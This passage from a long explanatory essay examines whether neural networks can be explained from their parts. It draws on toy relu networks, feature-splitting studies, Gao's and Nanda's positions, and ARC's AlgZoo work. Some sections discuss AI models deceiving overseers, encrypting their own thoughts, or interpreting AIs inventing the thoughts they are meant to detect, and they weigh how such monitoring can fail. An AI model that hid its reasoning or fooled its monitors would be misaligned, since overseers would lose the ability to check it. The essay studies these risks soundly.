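relu(1) − 2 relu(0) = 1

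and the difference network gives

relu(0) + relu(0) = 0

Neither answer is wrong, because exclusive-or isn't defined for an input of 0.5. If each input is within 0.1 of 0 or 1, each network's output is within 0.2 of the correct answer, so the description holds approximately near the four points where exclusive-or is defined.

Now let both inputs take any value from 0 to 1. The difference network's output is always the larger input minus the smaller. The sum network's output is x₁ + x₂ when the inputs add up to 1 or less, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ when they add up to more. Subtracting one output from the other gives

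- 2 × the smaller input, if the sum of the inputs is at most 1;
- 2 × (1 − the larger input), if the sum is at least 1.

The gap is therefore zero whenever at least one input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. A researcher who always fixed one input at 0 or 1 and varied the other would never find a difference between the networks. Robert's warning about experiments with a fixed background applies here too.

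Someone who knew how the networks work could have predicted the disagreement. The description of the sum network as "rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls" is less detailed than the weights and more informative than "exclusive-or". It gives the right answer for that network at (0.5, 0.5), and also at (2, 2), where the sum network gives −2 and the difference network gives 0. Supporters of the bottom-up program would need descriptions of this kind to predict what a large model will do in new situations.

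### Is there one true decomposition?

Unlike the tiny networks, large networks have no obvious set of parts. Researchers often speak as if there were a correct set to find. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints".

Williams and colleagues argue that nobody should take for granted that a network has one true list of features. They point to feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Researchers choose the autoencoder's size, so the features they find depend partly on that choice. Feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who assumes that one true list exists.

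Williams and colleagues take an alternative from biology. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event when studying a brain circuit, or explain the firing by the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and the choice between them depends on the question being asked, as it did for Kauffman's ways of dividing up a cell. Similarly, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

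They add that interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, since looking for mechanisms doesn't require treating lower levels as more real or more important. This is a good answer to critics who think the field recognizes only the lowest level, but it doesn't answer those who doubt that components at any level will explain a large model's behavior, because their doubt is about epistemic reductionism.

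The biological comparison is also imperfect, because channels are parts of nerve cells, while two dictionaries of features may not fit together so neatly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that small dictionaries miss some features that appear in larger ones, and that features in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. They advise researchers either to look for units by another method or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, which is close to what Williams and colleagues recommend.

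*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best reply. It assumes that a network builds every activation by adding up a few features from a long list, and it proves that under certain conditions there is only one efficient list. Any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. Two of the conditions are that features occur in varied enough combinations and that small groups of arrows don't cancel out. The three arrows on the sheet of paper meet the second condition only if their features always occur alone.

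Peng and colleagues give the analogy of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, that person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once there are enough different scenes to describe.

On this theory, a small dictionary has room only for the most common features, and a larger one should contain most of those plus rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text.

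Their theory can also explain feature splitting. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again in the largest dictionaries. This pattern disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per input as the largest ones. At least some splitting may therefore come from limits researchers set rather than from the lack of a true list.

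These results make it harder to treat feature splitting as evidence against a privileged list of features. But the proof assumes that activations are sums of a few features, and about 30% of the directions didn't persist. Peng and colleagues studied what the activations contain, not how a network computes them, so even a unique list of features wouldn't show which ones the network goes on to use, or how. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the features that sparse autoencoders find are underdetermined when researchers treat them as mechanisms.

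A network can have too many explanations even when everyone agrees on the purpose and the level. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also started from two different methods of computing exclusive-or and found that both matched the same network perfectly.

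These explanations give conflicting accounts of how one network does one task, so assigning them to different levels or purposes doesn't reconcile them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, or adopt stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They tested circuits only on inputs close to 0 and 1, where the sum network and the difference network would also look alike, so a wider range of inputs might eliminate some of the rival explanations. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would leave only one.

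Bushnaq and colleagues imposed stricter tests, but they are also unsure that there is a single correct decomposition. When they ran their method twice from different random starting points, the pieces from the two runs only partly resembled each other. They suspect that a range of decompositions may be equally faithful. Researchers can still look for better units without assuming that only one set is correct, since several sets could be good without every set being equally good.

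### Where the comparison with genetics fails

Researchers can read every weight in a network and change any of them exactly. Sharkey and colleagues point out that nobody has this kind of access to a living system. Researchers can rerun the same input with one weight changed and everything else identical, then restore that weight and change another, whereas a geneticist can't grow the same pea twice with only one molecule altered. Robert's problem with fixed backgrounds is easier to deal with in a network because researchers can also vary the background.

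Exact access to a network doesn't bring exact knowledge of what a change to it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece of their language model that helps it complete emoticons. They rewrote it by hand so that the model would tend to put an "o" after a colon, making a surprised face. The edit worked but had side effects elsewhere. Training a small set of added weights on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more, and training on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an unusually favorable case.

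Researchers also cannot check every input. The model in that experiment takes up to 512 units of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,277, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits. To support a general claim about the model's behavior, researchers therefore need either an argument like the algebra for the tiny networks or evidence from a sample of inputs.

Biologists knew about dominance long before they knew about DNA, so a reductionist in genetics could blame a missing explanation on missing molecular facts. Researchers studying a neural network have its lowest level, the weights, from the start, so missing weights can't be the reason they fail to explain what the model does. The hard part is finding useful units above that level.

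## What do people mean by "fully understanding" a network?

Anyone who has a network's weights already has a complete description of it, so people who hope to "fully understand" the network must want something more. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) tried to work out what that is. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students in ordinary courses learn to understand this code. But training gives the network millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

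### Understanding as a short description

Lillicrap and Kording think that people have so far understood only what they could describe compactly. Their simplest example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid ever losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for judging a position in Go. Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games even if we count only the reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options for each move. If each fact about a game ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, it would take more than 5,300 facts to get down to one game.

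The number of games is weak evidence, though, because some games with a huge number of positions have a short winning rule. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player who writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column will win, however large the heaps are.

Lillicrap and Kording's better argument is about the world that networks learn from. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No short rule generates facts like these. A network that knows them has to store them, and any description from which someone could rebuild the network has to contain them too.

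Neuroscientists sometimes hope for a description at a middle level, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reply that a gas can be described this way because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to birth. They therefore advise researchers to study how a network learns, meaning its architecture, training rule and training goal, which can be described in a few pages.

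They do allow that someone may find what they call an intermediate language, in which a programmer could write a network that plays Go without training it. This is a very demanding standard for understanding, since the explanation must be good enough to build a network from.

People can often understand a system without knowing every detail of it. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but it lists names alphabetically with a number beside each, and anyone can understand how it works without knowing the numbers. In the same way, a network might have a short explanation of how it stores and finds facts, together with a very long list of facts. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar division between compact principles and incompressible data, but their principles are those of learning.

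### Gao's goal and three ways to read it

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal of trying "to fully understand how neural networks work". He grants that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure progress without one.

To test an explanation of a feature, for example, researchers can use the explanation alone to predict when the feature will be active, then replace the real activations with those predictions. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can change activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised, so researchers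 have to use weaker measures for now.

Gao compares the benefit to that of a debugger, a tool that lets programmers look inside a running program. Programmers without one print a few values at a time and guess, and when they start using one they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

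One commenter replied by asking what exactly "full understanding" means, and considered three answers.

The most demanding meaning of "full understanding" is that one person could answer any question about the network without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no human can keep all of it in mind.

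A more modest goal is that a person could answer any particular question if given plenty of time, looking up details as needed. The commenter doubts that this is any easier if the answer has to be certain, because the person must also show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network would make it wrong. A third neuron added to the difference network shows why:

relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + 50 relu(x₁ − 9)

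When x₁ is 9 or less, the new neuron outputs zero, and the network still computes the difference between its inputs. At (10, 0) the difference is 10, but the network outputs 60. Someone who had explained only the original two neurons would predict the network's output correctly only when x₁ is 9 or less.

The commenter's argument shows that being certain of an answer requires accounting for every part of the network, but not that one person has to hold all the parts in mind at once. Mathematicians, for example, check long proofs line by line. But a person reading one weight per second, day and night, would need more than two years to read the 67 million weights of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, and about 32,000 years to read a trillion weights.

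Finally, the goal might be to answer questions much more reliably than other methods allow, though without proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the removed part look less important than it was. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call this goal "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic".

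Gao's measures fit this last reading best, because they test whether explanations are accurate without requiring proof. But he wants explanations to cover far more of the network than a pragmatic researcher would need for a particular task. The practical disagreement may be small, since the commenter likes most of the research Gao recommends and objects mainly to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

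Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a good explanation for each small set of inputs but none for all of them. In a relu network, local explanations always exist, because once we know which neurons output zero, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the sum network gives x₁ + x₂ on one side of a line and 2 − x₁ − x₂ on the other. But n neurons can be on or off in as many as 2ⁿ combinations, which for 512 neurons is more than 10¹⁵⁴. Like the list of mechanisms of dominance, a list of these formulas could be right in every case without showing what the cases have in common.

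### What Nanda gave up

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for something like an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Later in the essay he describes a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive. This is a lower standard than full understanding, since doctors learn a lot from MRI scans without fully understanding the brain. Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability will meet this lower standard within 5 to 10 years.

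Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to believe that looking inside was the realistic way to check that a powerful AI system was safe, because the system could fake its outputs more easily than its internal processing. He now considers this a double standard. He agrees that outward tests are unreliable, but says that methods for looking inside also have serious problems, including superposition and tools that only approximate what the network does. He doubts that any method will give human researchers "high reliability", by which he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

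Nanda still wants both kinds of test, because they may fail in different cases. Suppose outward tests miss 10% of deceptive models and internal tests miss 20%. If their failures are independent, only 2% get past both. But if the internal tests also miss every model that the outward tests miss, 10% still get through.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda says he once found it plausible that people could explain what every neuron in a network does and how they all fit together, though he thought even then that the project might well fall short. Researchers had found neurons that respond to curves in pictures, and he had worked out how a network does modular addition by studying its weights. He now says that the project hasn't worked out, although using a model's internals to learn about it has gone well.

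He has given up the reassurance that researchers understand so much of a model that the rest is too small to contain any deception. This reassurance is hard to get because what the unexplained part can do matters more than how much researchers have explained. In the network with three neurons, if the third neuron could never change the output by more than 0.1, someone who understood the other two would know every output to within 0.1. But its effect grows without limit as x₁ grows, so understanding the other two guarantees nothing about the output for large inputs.

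His team has accordingly changed course. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly matter for making advanced AI go well, with measurable tasks to show whether a method helps. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. They later proved good for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

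Nanda therefore rejects the claim that people can fully explain a large network in terms of its parts, but accepts a modest methodological reductionism, the view that looking inside is often fruitful. He also accepts methods that don't look inside. To monitor early versions of powerful AI, he would probably start by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

### The argument from complex systems

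Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the whole approach is mistaken. Their commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a reductionist method applied to a complex system, one with huge numbers of components and many weak connections among them. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

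Part of their argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person could keep in mind is less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

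Simple counting supports them up to a point. A one-kilobyte paragraph is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such paragraphs, while there are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible terabyte files. Almost no terabyte file can therefore have a one-paragraph description that fits only that file. But explanations don't usually have to single out one network. "Computes exclusive-or" describes both the sum network and the difference network, and is useful partly for that reason. The argument from size makes a short explanation of everything a model does very unlikely, but people could still briefly explain many of the things it does.

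Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that short explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They are right to worry, because if people use a model a million times a day and an explanation of its behavior holds 99.9% of the time, the explanation fails a thousand times a day. The third neuron in the example above is one such rare case.

However, the same worry applies to the top-down research that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. A single pattern for honesty is also a very short description of part of a very large model, so it may miss rare cases too. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about middle-level descriptions also apply here. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they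 want to control models rather than explain them completely, but they would still have to check whether the control works in rare cases.

The comparison with weather also supports their case less than it seems to. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and use physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move among them. They build up the weather from parts much larger than molecules. Bottom-up researchers do something similar when they study features instead of single weights.

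Hendrycks and Hiscott also write that in a complex system the whole is more than the sum of its parts. They mean that a system can have properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack. The sum network has such a property, because two relu neurons together can compute exclusive-or but a single one cannot, whatever its weights. This property is compatible with ontological reductionism, since the second neuron adds only more arithmetic.

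They add that models often keep most of their behavior when researchers remove entire layers, and take this to show that the organization of the components matters more than the components in isolation. This is an argument against studying neurons one at a time, but a much weaker one against studying circuits, because a circuit includes the connections among its components.

The table below sorts the positions by thesis. "Assumed" means that the author relies on a claim without arguing for it.

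| Author | What does the network consist of? | How should people study it? | Can people explain it by its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lillicrap and Kording | Assumed: weights and simple operations | Study how it learns | Perhaps never, after training on a complex task |
| Gao | Assumed: nothing beyond its components | Take it apart, starting with small models | That is the goal, but it may be impossible |
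| Commenter on full understanding | Left alone | Use a mixture of methods | Not completely, and not with certainty |
| Amodei | Assumed: numbers that compute | Take it apart | Probably well enough to diagnose problems |
| Nanda | Assumed: numbers and simple arithmetic | Use whatever works, often from inside | Partly |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Left alone | Start from higher-level patterns | Probably not |

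Nobody in the table denies that a network is nothing but its parts. They disagree about the methodological and epistemic theses, and this becomes confusing when someone moves from one thesis to another without noticing. Four such moves are especially tempting.

### "It is only arithmetic, so people can understand it"

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* comes closest to this argument. It observes that biologists don't seem discouraged by the difficulty of understanding living things, and that networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

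This can be read charitably as only a comparison. Lillicrap and Kording agree that a network should be far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment. They still think understanding it may turn out to be impossible. The phrase "designed and built" could also mislead, because people design the architecture and the training program but usually not the mechanisms that training produces.

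Nanda told 80,000 Hours that networks are lists of billions of numbers that use very simple arithmetic, but that we just don't know what any of it means. Encryption is also only arithmetic, and its purpose is to keep people from reading the result. A commenter on Gao's post worries that an AI system might encrypt its own thoughts.

The missing premise is that the arithmetic has a structure people can find and recognize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, but they don't assume that what networks consist of guarantees success. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

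### "Nobody can understand it, so it is more than its parts"

Hans Driesch reasoned roughly like this about his sea urchin embryos, but none of the authors above does so about networks. Hendrycks and Hiscott connect the two ideas in the opposite direction. They argue that because the whole is more than the sum of its parts, people will have trouble explaining it.

Lillicrap and Kording's position shows most clearly what is wrong with inferring that something is more than its parts because people cannot understand it. They say that researchers have a complete description of a trained network and still don't understand it. If their worst fear is correct and no human ever will, then networks are a counterexample, because people cannot understand them and yet they are nothing but their parts.

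### "Nobody can explain all of it, so taking it apart is the wrong method"

Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to making this argument when they conclude from the complexity of AI models that researchers should work from the top down. On a charitable reading, they judge the bottom-up program by a goal they attribute to it, which is to understand models in enough detail to engineer their behavior under all conditions. If the program can't achieve that and has no other use, people should spend less on it. They don't say that all such research should stop.

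Nanda thinks the program has other uses. He agrees that nobody will fully explain a large model, but thinks partial explanations have already helped. Biologists will never explain everything about a pea either, but they learned why some peas wrinkle by studying the parts of the machinery that makes starch.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that more than a decade of research has produced almost no returns. This is a better kind of argument than the one from complexity, because it gives evidence about whether the method is fruitful. Nanda disagrees with them about the record, but the three could settle much of that disagreement by looking at what particular methods have achieved, without deciding whether a complete explanation is possible.

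### "Researchers explained one circuit, so they will explain the rest"

As with Mendel's traits, how much researchers can infer from one success about the rest depends on how they chose what to study. Suppose only a tenth of a model's mechanisms are simple enough to explain. If researchers picked ten at random, the chance that they could explain all ten would be about one in ten billion, so ten successes would be excellent evidence that far more than a tenth were simple. But if they picked the ten that looked simplest, they would learn very little about the others.

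Gao reports that randomly selected neurons and connections in his team's models are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. The team also trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, and he only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing ones. He hopes to work up to larger models, and says an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, would teach researchers a lot about producing an interpretable GPT-2. Another commenter proposes fully understanding one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. These plans are sensible, but success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

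Amodei is more optimistic because of recent progress, though by his own figures most of the work remains. Researchers at Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so they had found perhaps 3% of them. They had also traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, out of what he expects to be millions. He is betting that researchers will find the rest, but he doesn't claim that success is certain.

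Interpretability researchers have already been disappointed once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview, recounts how their hopes rose after they found readable features in an artificially simple network of 512 neurons, and how people were confused again by 2024 or 2025.

### Who has to do the understanding?

Several of these arguments depend on the limits of the human mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott, for example, doubt that anyone could explain a huge model briefly enough for a person to grasp. An AI system with a much larger memory could use a much longer explanation. Lillicrap and Kording themselves suggest that superhuman AI might understand networks that people can't. Thomas Nagel's distinction applies here, since an explanation can exist even if no human could grasp it.

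AI systems already do part of the work of interpreting networks. Amodei describes how researchers at Anthropic use one AI system to label the features they find in another. A person labelling 30 million features at one minute each, without a break, would need 57 years.

Some researchers want to hand over much more of the work to AI. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) supports parts of both Gao's approach and Nanda's, but raises the concern that the ambitious program is indirect and potentially impossible. It proposes training AI assistants to do the interpretability. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained assistants of this kind to predict a model's behavior from its activations.

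Accurate predictions would make such an assistant useful, but they would not show that it understood the model. Anyone can already predict what a network will do by running a copy of it on the same input. An assistant has to do more than that, such as warn people about a behavior before it occurs or answer their questions in words they understand.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that an AI system that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the explanation. Researchers can check the system's explanations when they have another way to find out the truth, but they most want its help when they have no other way.

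*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is more hopeful. It concedes that someone could in theory build an AI system whose deception no friendly AI could ever find. But it says almost all AI safety experts believe that, in practice, a friendly and very capable AI with access to the training process could guarantee the safety of any much smaller system, apart from vanishingly unlikely exceptions. It compares this to software, where programmers have proved such things about real programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, even though nobody can prove them about every possible program. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people can write a program with the proof in mind, whereas ordinary training doesn't aim to produce a network that anyone can check.

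Nanda says he can't reason well about what AIs could achieve by doing the equivalent of thousands of years of brilliant interpretability research in a data center. He thinks something like this may well happen before AI becomes superintelligent. These AIs could inspect every feature in detail, or make discoveries that nobody now foresees. He thinks their help is probably the only way to reach high reliability, provided that people can trust or control them.

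This would also change what it means for a person to answer any question about a network given enough time. The person would ask the AI researchers, who would find the relevant parts and explain them in terms a human could follow. Someone who asked about the three-neuron network might get a clear and correct account of how the first two neurons compute a difference. To rely on that account when x₁ is 10, the person would have to trust that the AI had looked at the third neuron and reported what it found.

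## How far have networks been explained from their parts?

Researchers have taken two approaches to explaining networks from their parts. One is to derive a network's overall behavior, such as how often it answers correctly, from its weights. This resembles theory reduction, because the behavior follows from a description of the parts. The other is to explain how a network does one particular thing without explaining the rest of it, which is at best a partial explanatory reduction. So far, researchers have derived overall behavior only for tiny or untrained networks, and their explanations of anything larger are partial.

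### A network with ten weights

The strictest standard comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put a lot of work into one with 432 weights but failed to understand it fully.

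ARC counts something as an explanation only if it yields an estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the mistakes also gives an estimate, but requires no understanding of how the network works. But a deduced estimate can be worthless too. For example, if a network has to choose among ten positions, someone who hasn't looked inside could deduce an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore compares each estimate with random sampling to see which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computing.

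One family of networks in the collection finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest takes only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller one. It reads them one at a time, and its two neurons, p and q, carry their activations over from the first number to the second. ARC's researchers used what they learned from the trained network to write a perfect version by hand:

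After x₀: p = relu(x₀) and q = relu(−x₀)

After x₁: new p = relu(x₁ − p + q) and new q = relu(p − q − x₁)

Score for x₀: new p − new q

Score for x₁: new q − new p

After the first step, p − q always equals x₀. If x₀ is 3, for example, p is 3 and q is 0, and if x₀ is −3, p is 0 and q is 3. The second step therefore gives relu(x₁ − x₀) and relu(x₀ − x₁), which are the two neurons of the difference network. The score for x₀ is x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

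The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are slightly off. When x₀ is positive, its neurons compute relu(x₁ − a x₀) and relu(b x₀ − x₁), where a is at most 1 and b is at least 1. When x₁ is close to x₀, both neurons can be active, and the answer is right only if they balance. Suppose a is 0.8, b is 1.2 and the neurons count equally. If x₀ is 1 and x₁ is 1.04, the neurons give 0.24 and 0.16, and the network correctly picks x₀. If b were 1.3, they would give 0.24 and 0.26, and the network would wrongly pick x₁.

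ARC found that the trained weights balance to within about 1 part in 2,048. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point, the network should switch its answer along the diagonal line x₀ = x₁. The actual boundary is tilted away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the center. This leaves two thin slivers of wrong answers, which together cover 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve that makes every direction equally likely, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

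ARC uses a second test, surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidence left in an explanation, measured in bits. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights. A check that could equally well have come out either way adds one bit. For this network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, checking the regions away from the diagonal adds 4, and the two near-perfect balances add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC says only that 40 "plausibly matches" the bits of optimization, so even here the final comparison is a judgment.

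Surprise accounting also makes precise an old complaint about reductions that consist of a long list of cases. ARC's researchers could check this network region by region because it has only a few regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a deep network, a list of them could be correct in every case and still take more bits to write down than the weights. ARC would not accept such a list as an explanation.

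### A network with 432 weights

The network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the list of cases, and their estimate of the network's accuracy was about as efficient as sampling. They are less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

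The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers understood parts of it. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately like this:

new n₂ = relu(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = relu(x − n₂ − n₄)

Suppose the list begins 3, 1, 5. Both neurons start at 0. After the 3, n₂ is 0 and n₄ is 3. After the 1, n₂ is 3 and n₄ is 0. After the 5, n₂ is 3 and n₄ is 2. Their sum is always the largest number so far, and n₄ is the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum, or 0 if it doesn't.

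Other neurons help keep track of what the largest number would be without one of the earlier numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that uses this idea for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. The researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones. Their analysis relied on five neurons with few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected.

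By ARC's standard, this explanation of the network is incomplete, because nobody has used it to work out why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 80% or 99%. A reader might still find it fairly good.

ARC invited others to try, and several people did so in replies to *AlgZoo*. One commenter found a formula for four of the neurons. The activation of each is roughly

a × M + b × max(S, 0)

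where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and a and b depend on how long ago the largest one came. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in these activations. But the commenter found it by fitting it to recorded activations and could only partly say how the weights produce it, and had not yet looked at the other neurons in any detail.

Another commenter, Martin Keane, replaced every number in the list with zero except the two largest, and found that the network then got every answer right. Once he knew where the two largest numbers were, he could also predict fairly well which neurons would be active at each step. The relus then make no difference, and the rest of the calculation reduces to a single set of multiplications. But each ordered pair of positions has its own set, so a list of ten has 90.

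In reply to an earlier version of this analysis, someone asked Keane whether he could use it to estimate the network's accuracy. This is difficult, probably because his later formula uses only the two largest numbers, and in his experiment the network made no mistakes when given only those two. The network's errors, which occur in 4.7% of cases, must therefore come from the other eight numbers, so an explanation that ignores those numbers can't account for the errors.

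ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone matched sampling on this network. It also argues that understanding the networks in the collection is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, since language models can easily do the same tasks. This seems right if "fully" has ARC's meaning. It is less clear that a small network is easier to explain than a larger one doing the same task. Keane found that removing almost any neuron from this network badly hurt its accuracy, so it seems too small to keep its parts separate.

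### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC's researchers have beaten sampling on much larger networks, but only ones with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them on any input.

The difference network is a small example of the idea. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x₁ − x₂ also follows a bell curve with mean 0, but its variance is 2. The relu of a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π). Each neuron therefore averages √2/√(2π), or about 0.564, and the network's average output is about 1.128. Estimating that average by running the network on 10,000 random pairs would typically give an error of almost 0.01.

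In a deeper network, the numbers that reach the second layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues describe them with quantities called cumulants. The first are averages, the next are variances and covariances, and later ones measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate how each layer changes the cumulants, from the input through to the output. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation allowed, sometimes needing less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

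The method is especially good at rare events, which Hendrycks and Hiscott thought short explanations would miss. Using no more computation than sampling needs for 5,695 runs, Wu and colleagues could estimate, with an error of less than 30%, the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs. Sampling would almost certainly not encounter such an event in 5,695 runs.

However, a random network has no learned behavior to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that training can make some departures from the bell curve much more important, and that the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. ARC is also running a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on these methods. The contest uses random networks too, and its description calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

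These estimates also show the difference between deriving a network's behavior and explaining it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that most interpretability researchers want a partial, human understanding of networks, whereas ARC wants a full, algorithmic one. If ARC succeeds, a computer could deduce from a network's weights how often the network will do something dangerous, while the people reading the result still have no idea why. This would derive the whole from its parts, but it would not give anyone the kind of insight that the circle gives into clock addition.

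### Clock addition, revisited

Networks that do modular addition were for some time the best example of a trained network that people understood. Then Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the training setup can make a network learn a qualitatively different method, even from the same training examples. Some networks use more than one method in parallel.

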